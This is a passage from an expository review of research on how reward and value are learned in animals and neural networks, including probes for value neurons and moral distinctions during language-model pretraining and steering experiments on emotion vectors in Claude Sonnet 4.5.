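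Learning can add new rewards to the innate ones. Rigoli describes a 2005 experiment by John Parkinson and colleagues that tested whether a cue for food can become rewarding in itself:

1. Rats repeatedly saw a cue followed by sugar water.
2. The experimenters gave them sugar water together with a drug that causes sickness, so that it lost its appeal.
3. The rats could then press a lever that produced the cue and no sugar water.

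The rats still pressed the lever, though they should have stopped if they had wanted the cue only as a sign of sugar water. A learned value can therefore outlast the reward that created it, and this may be one way people come to value things that do nothing for their survival.

### Value depends on telling situations apart

Imagine an animal that eats red berries, which nourish it (+1), and green ones, which immediately make it sick (−1). The two are equally common, and the animal can't tell the colours apart, so for it there is only one state, "berry". If red and green berries alternate and the learning rate α is 0.5, the value of that state eventually swings between about 0.33 and −0.33. If α is 0.1, it swings between about 0.05 and −0.05. Either way the average is 0, and the animal has no lasting reason to eat a berry or leave it.

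Now suppose the animal's colour vision develops and the two kinds of berry become separate states, each with a value of 0. Over three berries of each colour, the value of red rises to 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875, and the value of green falls to −0.5, −0.75 and −0.875. The animal had a reward signal from the start, because it felt well or sick after every berry, but it could recognise that red berries are good and green ones bad only after its colour vision developed.

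An experimenter who tested this animal's choices would conclude that it began to learn value when its colour vision developed. That date would be correct for these berries but not for learned value in general, because the animal might have learned months earlier to prefer one smell to another.

Often the relevant difference isn't visible. *Recent advances in understanding the role of phasic dopamine activity* describes another experiment, in which a monkey always gets a reward after a short but random number of steps. With each unrewarded step, a monkey that registers only the lack of reward will expect less and so value waiting less, while one that has understood the sequence will value waiting more, because the reward must come soon.

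### How reward shapes perception

In a deep network, one with several layers, learning to predict value also shapes how the network represents its input. The early layers turn the input into a set of features, and the last layer turns those features into a value. Training uses the same prediction error to adjust both, so the network learns to represent differences in the input that help predict reward.

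A network with two weights is enough to show this. It computes a berry's value as V = *w*φ*c*, where *c* is 1 for a red berry and −1 for a green one, φ is how strongly the network registers colour, and *w* is how much colour affects value. After each berry, any weight the network is still learning changes by α × the error × that weight's effect on V, again with α = 0.5. The table compares two networks. The first already registers colour fully, so φ stays at 1 and only *w* changes, starting from 0. The second hardly registers colour and has to learn both weights, which start at 0.1. Green's value is red's with the opposite sign.

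| Berries eaten, of either colour | Red's value, colour already registered | Red's value, colour learned too |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 0.94 | 0.23 |
| 6 | 0.98 | 0.71 |
| 8 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

In the second network, perception and value grow together. Both grow slowly at first and then quickly, because each weight limits how much the other can change, so an observer might well report that both abilities appeared suddenly. If the input contains no information about colour, the network cannot learn to separate the berries, however long it trains. And if colour makes no difference to the reward, the error does not consistently push the network to represent it.

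*Emergence of belief-like representations through reinforcement learning* reports a similar result in larger networks. These were recurrent networks, which carry activity over from one moment to the next and so have a kind of memory. The tasks came from animal experiments in which the current observation doesn't fully reveal the state. An ideal learner would track *beliefs*, the probability of each possible state given everything observed so far. The networks had no information about the underlying probabilities and were trained only to estimate future reward. They learned to estimate it optimally, their prediction errors resembled dopamine recordings, and their internal activity came to resemble beliefs.

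Some networks with random, untrained connections also allowed accurate estimates of value. Their activity partly resembled beliefs, but only trained networks had activity that changed over time as beliefs should. The number of units in a trained network affected how closely its activity resembled beliefs, but not how well it estimated value. A system can therefore predict reward accurately while representing its situation rather poorly, so good value estimates are weak evidence of understanding.

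Song, Yang and Wang (2017), in *Reward-based training of recurrent neural networks for cognitive and value-based tasks*, trained pairs of networks. A decision network made choices, and a value network used the decision network's activity to predict future reward. These predictions guided learning in both networks. The trained networks reproduced findings about behaviour and brain activity from well-known animal experiments. An explicit estimate of value can be important for learning a skill even if it isn't used to perform it. Here, only the decision network chooses, so removing the value network after training would not change any choice.

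*Representation learning in the artificial and biological neural networks underlying sensorimotor integration* (Suhaimi, Lim and colleagues, 2022) compares mice and deep networks trained on the same task. In the best-performing network, representations of value and of what to do became richer with learning and closely resembled activity in the mice's posterior parietal cortex, a region towards the back of the brain. Both the network's and the mice's performance depended on these representations. The resemblance makes a shared method plausible but doesn't establish it, because the researchers evaluated thousands of networks, and two good learners of one task will probably have to represent some of the same things.

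### Reward prediction errors in a language model

Pretraining teaches a language model only to predict text, yet something like temporal-difference learning can also develop during it. Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2025) had Llama 3 70B, an openly released model with 70 billion weights, play a simple game in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*. The model chose left or right, which led to an apple or an orange, and then chose again to earn points. Its weights never changed, so it could learn only from the record of earlier rounds in its prompt. It often found the best moves, while a version with eight billion weights did no better than chance.

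The researchers broke the model's internal activity down into simpler features and compared them with the errors a temporal-difference program would make on the same rounds. The best match, in a layer near the middle of the model, had a correlation of 0.58. When they switched this feature off, the model scored worse and its choices were less like the program's. Switching off the feature with the weakest correlation did not make the choices less like the program's, but this comparison is weak because such a feature may have hardly been active.

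In a second task, the model predicted the moves of a program that was learning to cross a grid. Its predictions were better when the prompt listed the true rewards than when it listed random ones, so the model was using the rewards and not just copying earlier moves. Training on text plausibly encourages this, because stories, game records and arguments are full of agents pursuing goals, and predicting their next actions well requires estimating what they stand to gain.

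Even so, the feature may not be specific to reward. Demircan and colleagues note that the same kind of error can drive learning about which states follow which, without any reward. The dopamine findings don't settle this question for the brain either.

### Finding "value neurons"

Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, looked for the parts of a language model that predict its own success. By a neuron they mean one of the numbers that make up a layer's activity. They identified "value neurons" as follows:

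1. A model answers questions that have checkable answers, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.
2. A probe, in this case a small two-layer network, learns by temporal differences to predict the reward from the activity of one of the model's layers.
3. The researchers test the probe's prediction at the end of the question, before the model has written a word of its answer.
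4. They remove the probe's inputs, starting with those to which it gives the least weight, and see how few it needs.

The probe did about as well with less than 1% of its inputs. This held for models from the Qwen, Llama and Phi families, and on tests of mathematics, science, coding and following instructions. Xu and colleagues have not tested models with more than 32 billion weights.

The predictions were only fairly good. Given one question that the model will get right and one that it will get wrong, the probe scores the first higher about 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Question length alone gives 62%, and for the smallest model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, length was the better predictor on both tests. The value neurons may therefore partly encode a rough estimate of how hard the question looks. By the end of the answer, the figure was mostly above 80%, though on a different mathematics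 test.

To find "dopamine neurons", the researchers divided answers into paragraphs and had the model finish each answer several times from every paragraph break. If two of eight attempts succeed before a paragraph and six of eight succeed after it, the paragraph's prediction error is 0.5, the increase in the success rate. Again, a small set of neurons predicted these errors about as well as the whole layer did. One neuron's activity peaked when the model found a key step and dipped when it made a mistake, though the researchers show this in only a few selected answers. Across the layers of one Qwen model, the average correlation between predicted and actual errors was only 0.28.

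Using the predictions to choose the best of four candidate paragraphs at each break still gave better results than choosing at random, with average accuracy on a mathematics test across three models of 72.3% compared with 66.1%.

### What removing the neurons did

Xu and colleagues then zeroed the top 1% of value neurons in one layer of Qwen-2.5-7B-SimpleRL-Zoo, a model trained further with rewards for correct answers. The table shows the effect of zeroing them in the second layer.

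| Test | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (competition mathematics) | 75.2% | 37.0% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 93.0% | 52.8% |
| ARC (science questions) | 82.2% | 66.2% |
| PopQA (recalling facts) | 42.6% | 46.2% |
| EntityQuestions (recalling facts) | 27.2% | 24.2% |

The same operation in the fifth layer reduced accuracy on MATH500 to 1.2%. Removing 1% of neurons at random made almost no difference in any of the four layers tested.

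The neurons clearly matter to the model's reasoning, but it is much less clear that they matter because they represent value. The amount of petrol in a car predicts how far it will go, and draining the tank stops the car, but the petrol isn't the car's estimate of its range. Similarly, these neurons could carry part of the reasoning and predict success only because reasoning leads to it.

The length of the answers could also explain the contrast with recalling facts. A mathematical solution can take hundreds of words, while a fact takes only a few. If damage leaves each step with a 99% chance of being correct, a one-step answer will be correct 99% of the time, but a 100-step answer only about 37% of the time. Testing a long task that needs little reasoning, such as copying out a page, would help to separate the two explanations.

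Xu and colleagues call these experiments preliminary. They say the probe might select different neurons if given a different set of answers, and that some of the selected neurons may simply have unusually large activity, so that removing them disrupts everything downstream. They also say that an independent replication by Nell Watson helped them understand the results, but they don't report what it found.

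### Do value neurons exist before training by reward?

Some value neurons seem to exist before a model is trained by reward. Researchers compared Qwen-2.5-7B, before any reinforcement learning, with two models that others had made from it by rewarding correct answers. They trained a separate probe on each model to identify its value neurons, then measured how much the sets overlapped. When each set contained the top 1% of neurons, the original model shared about 44% of its set with each of the other two. Two random sets of that size would share about 1%.

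So training by reward probably builds on representations that pretraining has already formed. But the overlap could also have another cause. A descendant inherits the original's weights, so a probe might rely mostly on the same neurons with large activity in both models, whatever those neurons represent. A more direct test would measure the probe's accuracy at successive pretraining checkpoints and compare it each time with the accuracy of predictions from question length alone.

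"Value" in this research means expected success at a task. V(*s*) is the probability that the model will reach the correct answer if it continues from *s*, and does not depend on whether the answer is good for anybody. A sum about how many passengers drowned has the same value as a sum about apples if the model is equally likely to solve both. Even a perfect set of value neurons would therefore represent only learned value, and a model that had them might still not distinguish kindness from cruelty. It would have to learn that distinction from something else, such as the text it is trained on.

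## When do moral distinctions appear inside a language model in training?

In one small language model, a distinction between morally loaded and neutral sentences appeared within the first 1,000 steps of pretraining. A distinction between better and worse acts took about 3,000 to 5,000 steps, depending on the test. These results come from a single-author preprint (Reblitz-Richardson, June 2026) and are the most direct evidence available. They are easy to misread, because a test that depends on telltale words will show an early onset regardless of what else the network has learned.

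### Four tests on one training run

Reblitz-Richardson fitted linear probes to four sets of sentence pairs at each of 37 checkpoints of OLMo-2 1B, from step 0 to step 36,000. The table gives the onset for each set under his 70% rule.

| What the probe separates | Example pair | Number of pairs | Onset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morally loaded from neutral | "She betrayed the woman" / "She greeted the woman" | 240 | Step 1,000 |
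| Positive from negative | "excellent food" / "terrible food" | 210 | Step 2,000 |
| Better from worse acts, by context | "She lied to her parents to protect her younger brother today" / the same with "humiliate" | 200 | Step 5,000 |
| Correct from faulty syntax | "She handed the finished report" / "She handed finished the report" | 210 | Step 6,000 |

Each step covers about 2.1 million tokens, so 36,000 steps cover about 76 billion. The finished model trained on trillions of tokens, so all four onsets fall in the first 1% of its training.

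The earliest onset is for telling sentences with moral content from neutral ones, such as "She greeted the woman". A probe could pass this test even if it put "She rescued the woman" on the same side as "She betrayed the woman", so passing does not show that the model registers acts as good or bad. The sentiment probe does separate good from bad, but in sentences about things like food. Only the context probe separates better from worse conduct, so its onset matters most for the question of when value recognition begins.

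That onset is imprecise. Reblitz-Richardson divided the context pairs into sentences for fitting the probe and sentences for testing it in four different ways, and the onsets were 4,000, 4,000, 7,000 and 7,000 steps. The average of the four accuracy curves crossed 70% at step 5,000. He ran the syntax test with only one division and got 6,000, so moral context came before syntax in just two of the four runs. He tested the context probe on 80 sentences in each run. If the probe's true accuracy were 70% and the sentences were independent, chance alone could move its measured accuracy by about ten points either way.

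Small tests can suggest other orders of learning too. The 240 moral pairs come in equal numbers from six areas in Moral Foundations Theory, an account of moral concerns that Jonathan Haidt and colleagues developed. The areas are care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and liberty. At step 1,000, the best layer correctly classified all 16 test sentences about authority and 14 of the 16 about care. A difference of two sentences is too small to show that the model learned authority before care, and Reblitz-Richardson draws no conclusion from it.

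### Counting words predicts the order

Reblitz-Richardson also tested how well individual words alone could distinguish the sentences, by training a classifier on which words each sentence contained, without using their order or the language model.

| Test | Onset | Accuracy from word counts alone | Probe accuracy at step 36,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morally loaded words | 1,000 | 86% | 96% |
| Sentiment | 2,000 | 80% | 98% |
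| Moral context | 5,000 | 63% | 77% |
| Syntax | 6,000 | 59% | 77% |

The easier a test is for the word counter, the earlier its onset. Four tests can be ordered in 24 ways, so an exact match would occur by chance one time in 24. That is modest evidence, but the explanation is plausible. If "betrayed" always appears on the moral side, the probe can succeed as long as the network represents that word distinctly. The bouncing Climber created the same problem in the infant experiments, where a cue that accompanied the moral difference could produce the right answer by itself.

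One check would be to remove every pair containing a word such as "betray" from the sentences used to fit the probe, then test the probe only on those pairs. Reblitz-Richardson describes this check but did not run it for the moral words.

Even so, the model did change in the first 1,000 steps. Before training, the moral-word probe averaged only about 59% accuracy, although the sentences contained the same words. Training may have begun to group words that occur in similar contexts, so that "betrayed" came to resemble "deceived" more than "greeted". The model would then have learned something about words, but not necessarily anything about what is wrong with betrayal.

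Reblitz-Richardson also thinks the scores rose in different ways, with the moral-word and sentiment scores jumping from chance to their final level within a single interval of 1,000 steps and the other two rising gradually. His own figures for moral words don't quite fit this description. Average accuracy rose quickly but not in a single jump, from about 59% at the start to 73% at step 1,000 and 94% at step 4,000.

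### Does averaging put syntax at a disadvantage?

At each layer, the network represents each word in a sentence as a long list of numbers, and Reblitz-Richardson averaged these lists across the words before fitting the probe. Averaging can remove information about word order. Suppose the words of "She handed the finished report" contributed the numbers 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. If "the" and "finished" swapped places but kept their numbers, the average would still be 3, and no probe could detect the mistake from that average.

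A real language model loses less than this, because its activity at each word also reflects the words before it. "Finished" after "handed" produces different activity from "finished" after "the". But if the sign of a mistake appears at only one word in ten, averaging shrinks it to a tenth. Averaging also dilutes the effect of a loaded word, but that effect is probably larger to begin with.

Reblitz-Richardson notes that the context and syntax probes both levelled off at 77%, and that either the model or the method could be the limit. For moral context, the method is at least partly responsible, because a different test of the same sentences, described below, reached 83% at the same checkpoint.

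*Crosscoding Through Time* (Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut, 2025) tested grammar by comparing the probabilities that models gave to correct and incorrect verbs, such as "are" and "is" after a plural subject. The accuracy of Pythia-1B, another openly released model, was near chance after 128 million tokens and above 90% after 4 billion. It seemed to learn simpler cases at about 1 billion tokens, and later those with a clause between the subject and the verb. An earlier OLMo model with about a billion weights first improved markedly at 2 billion tokens and leveled off near 33 billion.

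OLMo-2 1B reaches 4 billion tokens at about step 1,900, well before the syntax probe's onset at step 6,000. The comparison is rough because the models learned from different text and subject-verb agreement is a different problem from word order. Still, it makes it likely that syntax came last in Reblitz-Richardson's order partly because of how he measured it. His four onsets therefore don't show that a language model learns morality before grammar.

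### Moral meaning in unfamiliar kinds of sentence

A probe that has only memorised particular words should fail on sentences where the moral difference depends on other words. The 200 context pairs allow this test because they come in four kinds, with 50 pairs of each.

| What varies | Labelled moral | Labelled immoral |
|---|---|---|
| Motive | Lying to one's parents to protect a brother | Lying to them to humiliate him |
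| Target | Giving the last loaf to a hungry stranger | Giving it to a wealthy stranger |
| Consequence | Keeping a secret that keeps a sister safe | Keeping a secret that keeps her hurt |
| Role | A judge accepting a gift to free an innocent prisoner | Accepting it to free a guilty one |

Reblitz-Richardson fitted the probe to three kinds and tested it on the fourth, repeating this until each kind had served as the test. In the finished model, the probe averaged 84.8%, with a low of about 80%. The word counter averaged 59.8%, because each kind shared almost none of its telltale words with the other three.

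The result developed early in training:

| Step | Accuracy on the unfamiliar kind |
|---|---|
| 0 | 55% |
| 2,000 | 67% |
| 5,000 | 78% |
| 9,000 | about 82% |
| 36,000 | 83% |

Accuracy passed 70% by step 3,000, whereas the earlier test put the onset at step 5,000 for the same sentences. The distinction was clearest in layers 8 to 10, but the earlier test averaged over all 16 layers, including those where the distinction is hard to detect. This probably explains part of the gap.

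This is much better evidence than the onsets, but the word counter is a weak baseline. It treats "hurt" as no more similar to "humiliate" than to "teapot", whereas a language model represents words with similar meanings in similar ways. A probe could therefore learn from three kinds of pair that pleasant words such as "protect" and "safe" go with the moral label, then apply this to "innocent" and "guilty" without combining the words into a sentence. A fairer baseline would be a classifier that uses similarities in word meaning but ignores how the words fit together.

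The pairs about strangers count against this simpler explanation. "Hungry" is a less pleasant word than "wealthy", but feeding the hungry stranger is the better act. A probe that followed only the pleasantness of words should get these pairs wrong, but accuracy was about 80% or higher on all four kinds of pair.

The scoring could weaken that argument. When the word counter was consistently wrong, Reblitz-Richardson reversed its answers and counted them as right, since consistently wrong answers still show that it had separated the sentences. If he scored the probe the same way, it could have got the strangers backwards and still scored high.

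Some of the labels are also debatable. A judge who accepts a gift to free an innocent prisoner has still taken a bribe, and giving bread to a wealthy man is odd but not wrong. The probe may be detecting something like whether an act turns out well for someone who deserves it. That would still be a form of evaluation that depends on more than one word, but a simpler one than judging whether an act is right.

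### After the scores level off

The moral-word probe reached about 94% accuracy by step 4,000 and hardly improved afterwards. Further development may not show in a score near its maximum, so Reblitz-Richardson added random noise to the network's activity and measured how much was needed to push the probe's accuracy below 60%. The average amount fell from 18.3 at step 4,000 to 4.7 at step 36,000, as if the distinction had become more fragile.

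Most of that change came from the scale of the activity, because the same amount of noise disturbs weak activity more than strong activity. When he adjusted the noise to the strength of each layer's activity, tolerance rose only slightly, from 13.8 to 15.0. So there is little sign that this distinction became much sturdier after step 4,000.

He also tested whether moral text helps build it. He trained separate copies of the step-1,000 checkpoint on three kinds of text: fables and fairy tales, bare statements such as "Stealing is wrong", and writing by Darwin. The moral-word probe ended at 74% for the tales and 75% for the other two. The copy trained on bare statements was more sensitive to noise, but after the adjustment for scale, its difference from the copy trained on tales was barely distinguishable from zero.

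The extra moral text gave no advantage over Darwin, but each text contained at most half a million tokens, and the model had already seen about 2 billion. The extra training also changed only a small set of added weights. A stronger experiment would pretrain two models from scratch, one of them on text with as much moral language removed as possible. If moral distinctions still appeared at the usual time, they would probably come from more general learning about people and events.

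### Dating inference, facts and arithmetic

None of the four probes tested reasoning, and Reblitz-Richardson says that even the context probe doesn't test moral reasoning. His results therefore can't show whether moral distinctions appear before reasoning. Other researchers have measured when other abilities appear during training in openly released models, usually with different methods.

The closest comparison is *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026), which includes tests of OLMo-2 1B itself. The model saw labeled examples. It could copy a label that had appeared more than once, but it was supposed to withhold an answer when every label had appeared only once. It already copied repeated labels at step 10,000, the first checkpoint tested. But at each of the first three checkpoints, up to step 150,000, it gave a label in at least 60% of the cases where it should have withheld one. From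 step 400,000, it did so in at most 17%. The 1B model never managed a harder task, which required finding the right label from an item's class. The 7B version managed it by 630 billion tokens, with 67% accuracy.

So in the same model, a probe could detect moral distinctions hundreds of thousands of training steps before the model made some simple inferences. The two measures are not equivalent, however, so this doesn't show that the recognition of value came before reasoning. Reblitz-Richardson fitted a classifier to the model's internal activity, whereas the inference tests required the model to produce the answer. Information can be present in a network before the network uses it. *The Geometry of Contextual Relations* (2026) found an example in OLMo-2 7B, whose internal activity came to reflect the order in which a passage mentioned people before the model could use that order to answer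 questions about them. A probe might therefore also detect the information needed for inference long before the model can answer correctly.

According to *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025), OLMo's recall of facts in English also levelled off early in pretraining, and the model was more likely to recall facts that occurred more often in the training text. Frequency probably matters for moral distinctions too. A model may take far longer to learn that simony, the sale of church offices, is a sin than to learn that betrayal is wrong, because "betrayed" is a much more common word.

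Some studies sample training too rarely to help answer this question. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) tracked facts at 105 checkpoints, but those from pretraining were about 14,000 steps apart. The whole rise in Reblitz-Richardson's transfer test, from step 0 to step 9,000, would fit between two of them. *Arithmetic Pedagogy for Language Models* (2026) describes a small model that first learned mainly regularities of language and then built arithmetic on them. This suggests an order for language and arithmetic but gives no date to compare with OLMo's moral onsets.

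Models seem to learn word forms very early. In *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition*, Shirin Abkenar, Fu and colleagues (2026) compared the probabilities models gave to correct and incorrect word endings, such as "I love books" and "I love book". Pythia models began to learn the correct forms by about 100 million tokens, or about step 50 on OLMo-2 1B's schedule. The researchers conclude that models learn word forms before meaning, because the models' representations of words began to approach their final state only after 1 billion tokens. But this measure of meaning shows when the representations settle, which may be long after they become useful. A model could distinguish "excellent" from "terrible" while its representations of both are still changing.

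The next table puts the main dates on a common scale of training tokens.

| Ability | Model | Measure | Tokens seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct word forms | Pythia, several sizes | Model's probabilities | Begins by 0.1 billion |
| Subject–verb agreement | Pythia-1B | Model's probabilities | Above 90% by 4 billion |
| Morally loaded words | OLMo-2 1B | Probe | By 2.1 billion |
| Sentiment | OLMo-2 1B | Probe | By 4.2 billion |
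| Moral context, unfamiliar kinds | OLMo-2 1B | Probe | By 6.3 billion |
| Moral context, average of layers | OLMo-2 1B | Probe | By 10.6 billion |
| Syntax | OLMo-2 1B | Probe | By 12.7 billion |
| Withholding an unsupported label | OLMo-2 1B | Model's answers | 315 to 839 billion |
| Finding a label by class | OLMo-2 7B | Model's answers | By 630 billion |

The safest comparisons are between rows with the same model and measure, and those are the rows in which the word-counting problem arises.

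The order in which abilities appear may nevertheless be fairly regular. *What Do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) tracked simple tasks, and combinations of them, in four families of models with between 410 million and 13 billion weights. The order in which models reached fixed levels of accuracy had a correlation of 0.81 across 45 pairs of models, where 1 would mean identical orders. Models usually learned combined tasks after their components. This fits the later onset of moral context, which requires combining "lied" with "protect".

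However, a fixed threshold favours that result. Suppose a combined task needs two components, and each succeeds independently with probability *p*, so the combination succeeds with probability *p*². When each component reaches 70%, the combination is at only 49%, and it reaches 70% when the components are at about 84%. The combination would seem to emerge later even if the model had nothing new to learn. Researchers could use this arithmetic to predict the delay, then look for delays longer than predicted.

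### The geometry of six moral foundations

A network could detect moral content without distinguishing cruelty from cheating or disloyalty. In another single-author preprint, *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (August 2026), Reblitz-Richardson fitted a separate probe for each of the six foundations and compared the probes.

Each probe's weights, *w*, define a direction in the space of possible network activity. To compare two directions, he used the cosine of the angle between them:

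cos(*w*₁, *w*₂) = (*w*₁ · *w*₂) / (|*w*₁| |*w*₂|)

A cosine of 1 means that the two probes look for exactly the same thing. A cosine of 0 means that the directions have nothing in common. Reblitz-Richardson averaged the cosines of all pairs of foundations at each checkpoint:

| Step | Average cosine | Average probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.06 | 51% |
| 1,000 | 0.18 | 73% |
| 2,000 | 0.31 | 87% |
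| 5,000 | 0.34 | 97% |
| 36,000 | 0.29 | 96–98% |

The six directions therefore became somewhat similar but stayed largely distinct. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that the relations between moral concepts form in the model before it finishes learning to detect those concepts. The evidence for that order is weak, because the cosine was close to its peak at step 2,000, when accuracy still had to rise ten points, but didn't reach the peak until about step 5,000, when accuracy was close to its final level.

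The early rise in apparent shared structure may also be partly due to the probes becoming more reliable. Each probe had 2,049 adjustable numbers but was fitted to only 64 sentences, so chance features of the sentences influenced its direction. This noise makes the directions look less alike than they are. If the true cosine between two foundations is 0.34 and each estimated direction has a cosine of 0.7 with its true direction, the expected measured cosine is about 0.34 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.17, which is close to the value at step 1,000.

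It is also uncertain whether what the foundations share is moral or emotional, and Reblitz-Richardson acknowledges that he has not separated the two. He built six non-moral probes in the same way, for sentiment, formality, grammaticality, tense, number and topic. In the finished model, their average cosine was 0.013, compared with 0.26 for the moral foundations at the same layer, so the method doesn't automatically produce a shared direction. But past tense and formality have no obvious reason to resemble each other, whereas betrayal, cheating and cruelty are all upsetting. A better comparison would use six kinds of upsetting event for which nobody is to blame, such as floods and illnesses.

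He tried to confirm the directions with other material, but the result was weak. He estimated them again in OLMo-2 7B from 30 published moral scenarios, five for each foundation. The new direction for care had a cosine of 0.19 with the one from his own sentences, and the six foundations ranged from 0.07 to 0.21. Directions for different foundations within his own sentences resembled one another more, with an average cosine of about 0.41 by the same method at the layer he displays. Five scenarios per foundation is very few, so noise could explain much of this, but the directions clearly depend a good deal on the choice of sentences.

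The preprint also examines dilemmas in which two foundations conflict, as when a nurse gives a dying patient an unapproved painkiller. In the finished model, the directions for the two conflicting foundations accounted for about 12% of a dilemma's direction, compared with 4% for the other foundations. The two contributed about equally. Reblitz-Richardson suggests that the model represents the conflict without having resolved it, so moral comprehension may precede moral judgement. That is possible, but he didn't test whether the model had reached a verdict, and results from a finished model can't show which came first.

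### What finished base models contain

The evidence on when moral distinctions appear comes almost entirely from small models made by one developer. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, a January 2026 preprint, covers a wider range of models, from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, with between 7 billion and 70 billion weights. It examined seven base models, which have only been pretrained, and seven post-trained versions of them.

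The researchers looked for five foundations, leaving out liberty:

1. They gave each model about 200 short scenarios for each foundation, and a similar number about breaches of social convention.
2. They averaged the model's activity over the scenarios in each group and subtracted one average from another to get a direction for each foundation.
3. They gave the model posts from the website Reddit that people had already labelled by foundation. The model did not see the labels.
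4. They measured how far the activity for each post lay along each direction.

All 35 combinations of base model and foundation reliably separated moral posts from the social-convention baseline. This comparison is more demanding than "betrayed" against "greeted", because breaking a convention can also attract disapproval. It resembles Turiel's distinction between hitting somebody and wearing pyjamas to school. The directions also carried over from invented scenarios to ordinary people's posts, which would have been difficult for a probe that relied on a few words.

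The separation was often slight. The researchers report that a moral post would outrank a comparison post more than 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. They used whichever layer separated the posts best, which favours a positive result. In the base version of Llama-3.1 8B, the direction pointed the wrong way in about a third of the layers. Post-training reduced that share to 4%, but it weakened the separation in some other models.

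These results show that moral distinctions exist by the end of pretraining in models of several sizes from several developers, and that a system can acquire them from text without a body or a social life. They don't show when during pretraining the distinctions appear, because the researchers examined only finished models. Nobody has yet run the moral context test on closely spaced checkpoints of a larger model. Reblitz-Richardson applied his moral-word probe to 20 checkpoints of OLMo-3 7B, but they were roughly 70,000 steps apart, which is too far apart to date onsets as early as those in the smaller model, all of which came before step 10,000.

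## When does a model's knowledge of value begin to guide its choices?

In one small model, a probe could tell better acts from worse ones within the first 1% of pretraining, but the model may not have used that distinction. Researchers test whether a model uses a distinction by changing the activity that carries it and checking whether the model's answers change. In several models tested this way, representations of value already influence answers by the end of pretraining. Post-training then changes how strongly each representation influences answers.

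### Changing the activity

*Steering* adds a direction to a network's activity, *ablation* removes one, and *patching* copies activity from one prompt into another. If *h* is a layer's activity and *v* is a direction of length 1 that represents positive valence, steering and ablation work like this:

- Steering: new *h* = *h* + α*v*, where α sets the strength of the push
- Ablation: new *h* = *h* − (*h·v*)*v*

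Suppose *h* were only two numbers, 3 and 4, and the first represented valence. Steering with α = 2 would give 5 and 4, and ablation would give 0 and 4.

In *Nine Emotion Centroids*, Radwan (2026) used about 450 short passages in nine categories, including joy, fear and neutral, to find a valence direction. Radwan then removed this direction while models judged whether sentences from film reviews were positive or negative. Accuracy fell from 88% to 82% in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, from 84% to 69% in Qwen3-1.7B, and from 88% to 50%, or chance level, in Qwen3-8B. Removing random directions lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point on average, though removing an equally prominent direction, such as one for verb tense, would be a fairer comparison.

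Ablation can show that a model needs a direction for a task even when steering with that direction doesn't work. Adding the valence direction changed what Llama and Mistral models wrote but did not work on Qwen or Gemma models, even though Qwen3-8B could not do the task after the direction was removed.

Venkatesh (2026), in *Negative Before Positive*, used patching on three small models. One prompt read "I just got accepted into my dream PhD program today", another had "rejected" instead, and a neutral one mentioned only an email about the programme. Copying activity from the good-news prompt into the neutral one made warm replies more likely, and copying from the bad-news prompt made them less likely. All three prompts had the same topic, so the models were not just reacting to the mention of a PhD, but they could still have been reacting to the single word "rejected".

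Good news had its largest effect a little past the middle of the network, and bad news had its largest effect in the early layers. This order describes how the model processes a single sentence and doesn't show which the model learned first. The score compared words such as "congratulations" with words such as "okay", "noted" and "sorry", most of which are neutral, so it separates warm replies from flat ones better than it separates good from bad.

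### Emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5

The most detailed test of this kind comes from Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, looked for directions that represent emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5:

1. They listed 171 emotion words, such as "happy", "desperate" and "brooding".
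2. The model wrote 1,200 short stories for each emotion, 12 on each of 100 topics, with instructions never to use the word itself or a direct synonym.
3. They ran the stories back through the model and averaged its activity over each one, starting at the 50th token, by which point the emotion should be clear.
4. They averaged the results for each emotion and subtracted the average across all emotions.
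5. They removed the patterns that varied most in emotionally neutral conversations.

This produces an *emotion vector* for each emotion. The vectors respond to more than emotional words. In one test, a user said that they felt great, had just taken some Tylenol, and were no longer in pain. The "terrified" vector was more active in the later layers when the dose was 8,000 mg than when it was 1,000 mg, although the two messages differed by only one digit.

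The 171 vectors differ mainly in valence. A single dimension accounts for 26% of the variation between them, and an emotion's position on it correlates at 0.81 with how pleasant people rate that emotion. Sofroniew and colleagues don't find this surprising, since a simple model of word meanings might show something similar.

### From valence to preference

To see whether the vectors affect choices, Sofroniew and colleagues wrote a list of 64 activities and asked the model which it would prefer in each of the 4,032 ordered pairs. They converted the answers into Elo scores, which are also used to rank chess players by who beats whom. Being trusted with something important scored 2465, putting data into tables scored 1374, and helping to defraud elderly people of their savings scored 583.

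The model tended to prefer activities whose descriptions activated positive vectors. Across the 64 activities, the correlation with preference was 0.71 for the "blissful" vector and −0.74 for "hostile". A correlation of 0.71 accounts for about half of the variation in preference, leaving the rest to other influences. The model's favourite activity, openly admitting when it is uncertain, scored 2885 but hardly activated "blissful".

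Next they steered the model by adding a vector to its activations while it read half of the activities. They left the other half alone and repeated the pairwise comparisons. The "blissful" vector raised the scores of the steered activities by 212 points on average, and the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that had an even chance of being chosen would have about a 77% chance with the "blissful" vector and a 15% chance with the "hostile" one.

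General disruption can't explain this, because some vectors raised the model's preference for an option and others lowered it. Across the 35 vectors tested, the more strongly a vector had correlated with preference beforehand, the more it shifted preference when added (*r* = 0.85). But the push was half as large as the model's typical activity, so the experiment doesn't show how much these vectors affect choices in ordinary use. Adding a vector may also work by changing how the model reads the option, as if someone had written "delightful" in front of "data entry". Either way, activity that represents positive valence helps determine the choice.

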